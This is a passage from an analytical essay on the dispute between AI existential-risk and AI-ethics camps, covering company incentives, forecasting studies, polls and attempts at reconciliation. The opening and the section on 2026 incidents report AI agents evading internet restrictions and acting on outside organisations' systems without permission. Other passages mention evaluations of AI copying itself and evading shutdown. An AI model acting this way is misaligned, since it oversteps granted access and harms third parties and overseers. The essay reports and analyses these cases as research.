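Some companies did briefly pause training on their own that summer. OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August. In September it halted more training after an agent got round its internet restrictions, and it shelved a model planned for October. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. Pauses cost money, so advertising alone probably doesn't explain them. But they followed incidents in which the companies' own agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and fear of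 lawsuits and regulators could have been reason enough. Seven months before Amodei's essay, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind. After that, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the document an American company files before first selling shares to the public. Investors can sue over false statements or important omissions in it. The State of AI, a news site, had argued in September that talking about existential risk had until then carried little risk for Anthropic and had set it apart from competitors. If Anthropic had expressed this fear only as advertising, it would be expected to have dropped the subject once lawyers and bankers were checking every sentence.

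In its S-1, Anthropic kept the warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. They took up 38 of more than 250 pages in the filing from SpaceX, which owns xAI, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

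The length of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing proves little, because companies going public commonly list every risk their lawyers can think of, as the finance professor Jay Ritter notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Disclosing a risk helps a company defend itself if it is sued later. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi was struck that the company mentioned extinction only briefly and otherwise tried to sound like a normal business.

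Two other statements in the filing are more useful. Anthropic tells investors that the rules it supports could "slow our growth relative to competitors", whereas the capture claim assumes those rules would help the company. According to thezvi's reading, Anthropic's main business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Its chief executive wants the industry to slow that same process.

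The claim that AI companies lobby against the rules mostly fits OpenAI, Google and Meta. Anthropic is harder to classify. It has supported some binding rules and given up government business over its principles, but it also markets itself to corporate customers as the careful choice. Its executives may well both believe their warnings and profit from them.

### Jobs, computing power and access

Companies also influence the debate through their hold on research. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that almost 70% of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. They also found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. A university researcher who wants to study the most capable systems therefore usually has to join a company or ask one for access.

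Inside the companies, researchers compete with product teams for computing power. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligent systems. Fortune reported in 2024, after the team's leaders had resigned, that the team never received it. Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety in a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

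Many AI companies' terms of service forbid users to attack a model or get round its safeguards, but outside researchers often have to do this to test its safety. Those who depend on an account that the company can close have reason to be careful. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked the companies to promise not to suspend or sue people who did such testing in good faith.

The best evidence that companies affect research agendas comes from Ilan Strauss and colleagues, who in 2025 compared 1,178 safety and reliability papers from leading AI companies and universities. Company research had increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and less on problems that appear once people use a product, such as bias. This pattern favours the AI safety community's subjects over those of the AI ethics community. It helps the long-range position less, because companies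 also have a commercial reason to do alignment training and testing, which make a chatbot easier to sell.

There is much less evidence that industry money changes findings. The clearest comes from medicine, where a 2017 Cochrane review found that drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than others. Nobody seems to have made a comparable measurement for AI. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla showed in 2021 that more than half of the AI professors whose funding they could trace at four leading universities had taken money from large technology companies, but they didn't test whether it altered the results. There are individual cases of pressure. In 2020, Reuters reported that managers at Google had told researchers to "strike a positive tone" in one paper. Until 2024, OpenAI could threaten departing employees with the loss of their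 shares if they criticised the company.

Researchers could test whether payment biases evaluators by comparing what company-paid and independent evaluators find in the same model. This will matter more if Anthropic's draft bill passes, because it would let AI companies pay their own evaluators. The fee couldn't depend on the result, but the evaluators would still want the company to hire them again.

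## Do arguments and incidents change minds?

Few researchers have tested whether arguments or events change people's minds about AI risk. Doing so requires asking the same people what they think before and after, because money and laws can give a position influence without persuading anyone that it is true. In the most careful attempts, people who already held firm views barely changed them.

### Paying forecasters to persuade each other

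From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 superforecasters and experts on AI and other threats to humanity, and offered them money for persuading one another. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The experts' final median estimate of the chance that it would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. People who gave high estimates of the danger from AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear dangers, so part of the disagreement probably had little to do with AI.

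Some readers of the results suspected that the superforecasters had never heard a strong case for AI risk, so the institute tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and much more contact between them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this second attempt. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds.

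Eleven of the participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff suggested candidates for the concerned group. For eight weeks the participants argued on a private forum and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

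Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered only extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
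| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small change was partly due to outside events. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments or the public had started to respond to the danger after GPT-4 came out. One cited "a public statement by most of the leading figures", presumably the extinction statement of May 2023. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

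### Why eight weeks of argument did so little

In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side used, so misunderstanding wasn't the main obstacle to agreement. The concerned participants knew that sceptics considered it very hard to kill literally everyone, and distrusted theoretical arguments without real examples. The sceptics could explain why a machine with almost any goal might seek power, and why competition might make AI companies careless.

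The groups also tried to find events before 2030 that would change their estimates. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising. These are some of the ones that mattered most to one side or the other:

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of the event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
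|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI reaches 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
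| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |

The METR question narrowed the gap most, but only slightly. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a concerned participant, "Yael", whose risk estimate began at 22.9%, and a sceptic, "Blake", who began at 0.2%. If METR reported those abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would hardly move, so the gap would grow from 22.7 percentage points to about 30.3. If METR had found nothing by the end of 2030, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19.2. The pair's combined forecast for the finding is 22%. The expected gap is therefore 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, roughly one point less than at the start. That reduction comes mostly from Yael becoming less concerned if METR finds nothing.

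The sceptics' low starting estimates also limited how far they could expect to move. Someone who gives an event a 0.1% chance can't consistently think they have more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already contributes 0.1% to their current one.

When one side starts from a very low probability, two people can also interpret an event the same way and still end up further apart. Suppose both agree that an event is twice as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each should double the odds they give to catastrophe. A person at 25% (odds of 1 to 3) then moves to 40%, and a person at 0.1% moves to 0.2%, so the gap between them grows by about 15 points. To bring the sceptic up to 25%, the event would have to be more than 300 times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. Hardly any argument,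 and few events short of a disaster, could provide such strong evidence.

Most of the disagreement concerned the decades after 2030. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would surpass human thinking in nearly all economically relevant fields. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force determining the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were closer, with the concerned group giving a 40% chance and the sceptics a 30% chance that AI would lead to extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being.

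Many of these sceptics would therefore reject the sceptical view that catastrophe is too unlikely to guide policy. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond the same way to a 25% chance of catastrophe as to a 1% chance that most of humanity would die.

Rosenberg and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to differences in general outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the extinctions of large mammals that followed the arrival of humans. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust arguments with many steps. *Why They Disagree* reports a similar divide in podcast interviews with other experts, so the divide among these 22 people was probably not unusual.

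Each side was also most willing to follow people who shared its views. If leading alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that people expect those whose judgement they trust to have good reasons for changing their minds, though it could also be conformity. Either way, an argument would spread slowly from one group to the other, because the people best placed to make it are the ones the other side trusts least.

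The experiment may understate what argument can do, because the organisers chose people who had already resisted it. The sceptics had kept their estimates below 1% through months of debate in the tournament. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations in general. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they hadn't, and 41% that it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run studies that showed when each side's theory held, but nobody can run such a study on extinction.

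### What the forecasts of 2022 got wrong

Some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups underestimated AI progress. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts.

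Overall, the worried experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate on the 38 settled questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons. Participants' accuracy was also unrelated to their estimates of long-term risk. A sceptic therefore has no general reason to defer to the worried experts, but he does have reason to reconsider how soon he expects AI to become powerful. He and the experts disagree widely on that question, and the superforecasters' worst misses were about the speed of AI progress.

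### An evening at Harvard

Newcomers change their minds more easily. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a book talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

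The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median could only move from the midpoint of one range to the midpoint of the next. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 chose a higher range and six chose a lower one.

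The change depended on how much people already knew. Of the 15 who had previously heard or read a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight kept their estimates and two lowered them. This pattern fits the adversarial collaboration, where well-informed people on both sides mostly kept their views, but ten people are too few to show that experts found the talk unconvincing.

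The audience was very different from the general public. They had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title, and before Soares spoke, 57% of them already put the risk at 40% or more. The question also included the assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which probably raised the estimates. Some may have felt they ought to agree with Soares, who had just spoken to them and was one of the two people who ran the study. The study had no comparison group. It also had no later survey, so the change may have faded within a week.

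Still, the result bears on whether experts who know little about AI safety worry less because they haven't heard the arguments, a question left open by Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* At Harvard, the people least familiar with the subject began about as worried as everyone else and then moved the most. Hearing the arguments does seem to raise concern, at least for an hour, among people willing to listen.

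### Two readings of the 2026 incidents

The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration said real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory would. In 2026, AI agents being tested acted on outside systems without permission, and both sides could reconcile this with their existing views.

On one reading, the incidents are early evidence for loss of control. The agents took unauthorised actions that affected outside organisations, and in the best-known case the staff running the test didn't know. If a much more capable system behaved the same way, people might find out too late to stop it.

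The other reading is that these were ordinary failures of engineering and oversight. Bloomberg's editors argue this in *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, an editorial republished in The Korea Times, and call for prudence. They write that follow-up analyses, which they don't name, blamed the incidents less on mysterious new abilities than on flaws that can be fixed with known security practices, such as better isolation of tests and continuous monitoring. They add that AI-assisted hacking has so far meant faster or more sophisticated use of traditional methods.

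The two readings conflict less than they seem to. Poor isolation in a test explains how an agent could reach an outside system, but not why it then acted there without permission. A fixable flaw is reassuring only if companies fix it. In 2023 a concerned participant called Teshi complained that the leading laboratories neglected straightforward safety measures, while a sceptic called James thought that AI experts underestimated how many guardrails people would build. Teshi could take a poorly supervised test as confirmation, while James could take it as an early warning, after which people would build the guardrails he expected.

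By the strict definition, people did not lose control in these incidents, because the companies could still stop their agents, as far as anyone has reported. The incidents also don't resolve the METR question, which requires an evaluator to conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside a test. Unauthorised access to another organisation's system is at most a part of that. Even if an evaluator reached that conclusion, the median sceptic's estimate would rise only from 0.1% to 1%. Some concerned participants said it would make them less worried, because it would mean that evaluators were catching dangerous behaviour in time.

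The incidents therefore provide moderate evidence. They make it harder to claim that AI agents only do what people tell them. They provide much less evidence about whether people could stop a far more capable system, which is the question the estimates mainly depend on.

### Speaking out and changing one's mind

Several researchers gave public warnings in the autumn of 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, explained his resignation in a long thread on X. According to the international relations scholar Yossi Mekelberg, Evan Hubinger was replying to Coxon when he warned of a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade. Mekelberg describes the public reaction as a mixture of dread and dismissiveness. The same month, the Brazilian magazine Exame reported on a paper by more than 20 researchers who warned that AI progress could become uncontrollable. In some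 of their extrapolations, which they called tentative, AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028.

Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, went further and called for a pause in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). He offers his 50% estimate as a rough one that reflects how many basic questions remain unresolved. He expects them to stay unresolved until it is too late to change course, so he wants governments to act without waiting for agreement. The adversarial collaboration partly supports him, since resolving even its best question about the years before 2030 would close only about a twentieth of the gap. But disagreement about the facts doesn't by itself favour a pause. Someone who thinks the danger is very small could accept everything Irving says about uncertainty and still prefer less drastic precautions.

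None of these warnings shows that the incidents changed anyone's mind. To show that, we would need an estimate from the same person from before the incidents. Irving has spent almost a decade thinking about what could go wrong with AI, so his concern is not new. Coxon and Hubinger may also have held their views for some time before making them public.

People can become more willing to speak without becoming more worried. A researcher who publicly puts the risk at 10% takes less of a risk once a colleague has resigned over the same fear. Hundreds of people signed the extinction statement in May 2023, even though researchers' average estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome was lower that autumn than in 2022. A prominent public warning can also lower the estimates of people who were already worried, because it makes them expect a better response, as happened with the concerned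 forecasters who became less worried in spring 2023.

The clearest change of belief in late 2026 came when the *AI 2027* forecasters, who were already worried, brought their dates forward. They did this because of METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress rather than the incidents. No well-known sceptic seems to have announced a change of mind because of the incidents.

Institutions that had doubted the danger mostly kept their position as well. The Pentagon rejected Coxon's warning, and Donald Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown. Bloomberg's editors cited the International AI Safety Report, the Stanford AI Index and a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence as evidence that experts don't agree that extinction is likely. This fairly answers claims of a consensus, though experts also don't agree that the danger is negligible.

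### Public opinion

Polls taken during the alarm found that the public was worried. The Associated Press-NORC Center surveyed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. In the survey, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said its speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. Adults under 30 were more worried than those over 60.

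An earlier poll, published on 18 September in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and they were optimistic about what AI could do for science.

Neither poll shows that the incidents caused this concern, because neither has an earlier result for the same question. The nearest baseline is a July 2023 YouGov poll that Kestin and Soares cite. YouGov put the wording of the extinction statement to 1,001 US voters, and 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That figure can't be compared directly with the 64%, since someone may think AI is moving too fast because they worry about jobs, or may support work on extinction risk without wanting AI to slow down. But it shows that most American voters would endorse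 a warning about extinction three years before the incidents.

About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024, compared with 93% of Soares's audience before he spoke.

The AP-NORC poll also asked what the government should do about AI. About eight in ten adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers, so at least about six in ten must have given both answers.

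## Must the two concerns compete, and have attempts to join them worked?

People answering a poll can endorse as many priorities as they like, but legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money. People who prioritize present harms have long argued that when these institutions attend to extinction risk, they do less about harms already under way.

### The distraction claim

Roytburg and Miller use the name "Distraction Argument" for the claim that talent, money and attention are finite, so whatever goes to improbable catastrophes is lost to the people AI harms now. On this view, the result is "deferred justice", in which fairness has to wait until somebody has dealt with the speculative dangers. Kate Crawford made this argument in a 2016 New York Times article, calling the alarm about superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence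 today". Baum's *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018) quotes the passage as typical of its time.

Critics sometimes use the word "distraction" to question the motives of people who warn of extinction. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) collects several examples. Emily Bender has accused such people of "ridiculous distraction tactics", and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson suspected that the real purpose of the 2023 extinction statement was to slow or misdirect the EU's AI Act. The argument from scarcity does not assume bad motives and is easier to test.

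In 1988, the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk published the theory that best supports the view that the two concerns compete. They treat public attention as a scarce resource, for which problems compete in "public arenas" such as newspapers, courts, parliaments and foundations. Each arena has a limited carrying capacity. A front page has room for a few stories, and a committee has time for a few hearings. A problem's prominence therefore doesn't depend on objective conditions alone, and a problem that gains attention is likely to displace another unless capacity grows (Nisbet and Huge, 2006, *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*). Arenas also need drama to hold people's interest, and success in one arena helps a problem in the next. Extinction is more dramatic than a faulty hiring tool, so ethics researchers have some reason to worry that it will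 displace the problems they study.

The model doesn't predict which problem will lose attention, though. In Nisbet and Huge's own case, environmental groups announced in September 2000 that they had found StarLink, a genetically modified maize approved only for animal feed, in taco shells. Food companies recalled millions of boxes, and press coverage of plant biotechnology reached a record. But the story had to compete with news unrelated to food, first a very close presidential election and then the disputed vote count in Florida, and regulation barely changed. An article on AI and extinction may likewise replace one about taxes and leave the reporter who covers biased software with as much space as before.

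*Mental Health Care Access Among Arab Immigrants in the United States*, a study that applies this model, explains that problems compete on two levels. Different framings of one subject compete with each other, and whole subjects also compete. Safety and ethics are rival framings of AI, but if fear of extinction draws more attention to AI as a subject, people who study discrimination may get some of that attention. The theory can't predict whether this gain would outweigh the effect of competition between the two framings.

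### What headlines did to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on ordinary readers. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with different participants each time: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the New York Times to keep the style consistent across groups.

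Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The extinction headlines did raise the ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The effects on ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group, bear on the distraction claim:

| Rating of immediate harms | First measurement | Repeat in June |
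|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they corrected for the likelihood that some results would look significant by luck. After the correction, only the +0.18 was significant, and it is in the opposite direction from distraction. The only result that suggests distraction, the −0.42, narrowly missed significance (an adjusted p-value of 0.051). That drop disappeared in June, when more people took part and each rated every statement rather than one picked at random for each type of outcome. The published coefficient and p-value imply that the true effect in June was probably between about −0.2 and +0.4 points out of ten, so a slight distraction is still possible,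 but a large one is unlikely among readers like these.

The experiment is limited because participants rated each risk on its own scale and could mark them all as grave without having to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi also had some participants rank the risks, which is closer to a real trade-off, but their published test of the claim uses the ratings. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also a weak substitute for following months of news.

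More importantly, none of the three studies tested editors, legislators or funders, who have limited space, time and money to allocate. An editor may be convinced that biased software is harmful and still give the front page to extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence against a simple distraction of individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It contrasts Hoes and Gilardi with Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms harder to see.

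### Signs of crowding out in institutions

Global health scholars judge whether a disease is on the agenda by pledges, budget commitments and policy changes, according to *The rise and fall of global health issues*. Nobody seems to have done this systematically for the two kinds of AI risk, but some of the data exist. Ethics kept its share of papers at the big AI conferences while safety's share rose thirteenfold. Ten foundations pledged $500 million to Humanity AI two and a half years after extinction became front-page news. Neither fact fits a strong version of the claim that safety distracts from ethics, although ethics might have grown faster without the competition.

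The strongest evidence that concern about catastrophe displaces work on present harms is Britain's AI Security Institute, which dropped its work on bias but kept its work on loss of control. Even there, it is hard to blame fear of catastrophe, since the same government never introduced the binding rules it had promised on powerful models. In Washington, the administration that attacked discrimination laws also dismissed talk of extinction, and the EU gave practical reasons for postponing its rules on high-risk uses. The main setbacks for the present-harm position since 2025 came from governments that wanted less regulation or disliked its aims, and had little to do with the long-range position.

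### Proposals for a truce

Baum called people who want attention for existing and near-term AI "presentists" and people who want it for radically transformative AI "futurists". He noticed that both groups include researchers who care about AI mainly as an intellectual achievement. He wanted the "societalists", the people in both groups who care about AI's effects on society, to work together and win the rest over. They could press for new social norms among AI researchers, do technical work that makes any AI more beneficial, and support policies that cover both near-term and radically transformative AI. They could do all this without deciding which danger comes first. He also advised emphasising near-term AI in many cases, because researchers and policymakers were more interested in it.

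Some of what Baum wanted has happened. Conferences now ask authors to think about social effects, and both literatures have grown enormously. Ethics and safety researchers still clashed in 2023. His plan addressed indifference to these effects, which neither group had ever accused the other of. He did expect societalists to keep arguing about which effects to focus on, and considered this normal politics.

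Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019 that the divide was a mistake because near-term and long-term concerns are connected. Research that makes today's systems more reliable may help with stronger ones, and the rules and institutions that governments create now will shape how they handle later systems, so each side would benefit from following the other's work. The technical part of this argument has held up fairly well. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that ethics researchers use autoencoders, networks that learn a compressed version of their data, to study bias in a model's representations, while safety researchers use them to discover which concepts a model has learned. Ethics and safety projects still compete, however, when a funder can't support both.

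In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement". Judges often agree on a verdict without agreeing on the theory behind it. Stix and Maas thought the two AI communities could likewise support particular policies, each for its own reasons. Sætra and Danaher suggest this might work for audits of algorithms and bans on military uses.

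This is probably the most practical of the proposals because it requires nobody to change their mind, but the details are hard to settle. Both communities like audits, but an auditor can spend a week checking whether a model treats Black applicants fairly or whether it can break into a power grid, and the contract has to specify which. The two concerns can also be separated after an agreement, as when the EU postponed most of the AI Act's duties on high-risk uses but not those on systemic risk.

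Sætra and Danaher want the disputants to separate the assessment of a risk, meaning how likely runaway AI is and how bad it would be, from the politics of risk, meaning who gains when people talk about it. A critic could then say that talk of extinction suits the companies without having to deny that the danger exists. For the assessment, they suggest a grid that companies use to plot likelihood against impact. In their tentative version, extinction is unlikely with a very high impact, while discrimination is extremely likely with a lower impact. They compare the situation to a chemical company whose managers have to prevent spills this year and also prepare for a future in which nobody wants the product. Competent managers do both, in proportion. A company doesn't always have to act on a risk in the grid, since it may tolerate the risk, reduce it, pass it on to someone else or stop the activity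 that causes it.

The grid is less useful when people disagree about where to place a risk. The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment finished with estimates of existential catastrophe more than a hundredfold apart, and a grid that labels both "low" hides that gap. It also doesn't show who bears a harm, which matters a great deal to the ethics side. Sætra and Danaher admit that some critics would refuse to use it at all. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace the fear of extinction to eugenics, would see even filling in the grid as conceding too much.

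### Catastrophe by accumulation

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh gives a reason to think the two concerns are partly about the same thing. In a 2025 paper she distinguishes decisive existential risk, the familiar scenario in which a superintelligent system causes disaster abruptly, from accumulative risk, in which no single system is to blame. In the accumulative scenario, manipulation, surveillance, insecure infrastructure and economic disruption weaken a society over years, each making the others harder to repair, until the society collapses under a shock it could once have survived. If that happened, people who worked on misinformation in 2026 would have been working on existential risk, even if they didn't call it that.

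*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests ways in which today's systems could affect existential risks from sources other than AI. Among safety researchers, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people could lose influence over their economies and governments gradually, without any AI system abruptly seizing power. Their argument is a version of the slow catastrophe, which suggests that Kasirzadeh's attempt to connect the two concerns can work to some extent.

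The accumulative account would still rank some present harms low. A landlord's biased screening software can ruin a family's year without making civilisation any more fragile, and Baum had already pointed out that present cases of racial bias may have limited long-term effects. People who hold the present-harm position think such a case matters for what it does to the family, so they may not welcome a theory that values it as a contribution to something bigger. The accumulative account also has the same evidence problem as the decisive one. Societies have survived wars, depressions and plenty of propaganda, and nobody knows how much accumulated damage would be too much.

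### Mostly silence

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways in which the communities deal with each other. They then had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, score 3,536 papers on how far each engages with the other field and how far it combines the two fields' ideas:

| Mode | What it looks like | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Ignoring the other field's positions | 96.0% | 94.8% |
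| Radical confrontation | Trying to discredit the other side | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Sharing a venue or a paper, with the two concerns side by side | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | Working on a shared problem while stating the disagreements | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other field, which fits Olle Häggström's impression that the hostility is lopsided. But only 26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers did so. The quarrel appears much milder in journals than on social media, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their data may miss what happens on social media.

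Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the model put a paper in that category if it scored low on both scales, so the 95% figure sounds worse than it is. A paper on why a face-recognition system fails in poor light, for example, has no particular reason to discuss superintelligence. The researchers' check on the scores is also less independent than it appears. They scored 272 papers themselves, and their agreement with the model was modest at first (a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination). It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they had read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores.

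About 31% of the bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, such as whose values a system should learn, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. None of the 59 bridging papers deals with robustness against attack, which 20% of the disengaged papers cover. The two fields thus discuss values together but do their engineering separately. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would like them to share specific problems instead. In one persuasive example, ethics researchers want models that protect the privacy of the people in their training data, and safety researchers want models that withstand manipulation. A mathematical proof shows that learning to do both is harder than learning to do either, so a team that pursues one goal may unknowingly make the other harder to reach.

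Researchers from the two fields seldom write papers together, and a shared conference may not be enough to change that. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, most of them recruited through the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a young professional body that serves both communities. Almost all agreed that studies of human participants were valuable, but technical researchers valued them less than the others did and collaborated less across disciplines. The fields therefore stay apart partly because they accept different kinds of evidence, and the proposals for a truce do little to address that difference.

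### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit, is the largest attempt to cover both concerns in one document. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated experts to comment on drafts, but Bengio and his writers kept the final say. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, who disagree on most of the issues in this debate, and Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to fill in AI Impacts' survey.

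The writers could work together partly because they summarise evidence and recommend no policies. The first edition sorted risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It listed bias and loss of control together as malfunctions, and included unemployment, privacy, copyright and environmental damage among the systemic risks. It reported that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others give it a modest probability but think it deserves attention because it would be so severe. It did not report how many experts hold each view.

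This way of recording disagreement has made the document a useful shared reference for people with opposite aims. Bloomberg's editors cited it in 2026 to show that experts don't agree that extinction is likely, and someone who wanted to show that serious scientists consider loss of control possible could cite the same pages. Bo and colleagues cite its calls for better records of the harm from deepfakes and for experiments on manipulation by AI. Researchers who focus on present harms also want both.

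The report has worked less well as a lasting union of the two agendas. For the second edition, in February 2026, the writers narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI's abilities. Loss of control, cyberattacks, biological weapons and the labour market kept their own sections, while bias, privacy, copyright and the environment lost theirs. There are respectable reasons for a shorter report, and other bodies study those subjects. But most of what the writers cut concerned present harms, which is what Hilgartner and Bosk's model would lead an ethics researcher to fear.

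### A ban that Steve Bannon and Susan Rice could sign

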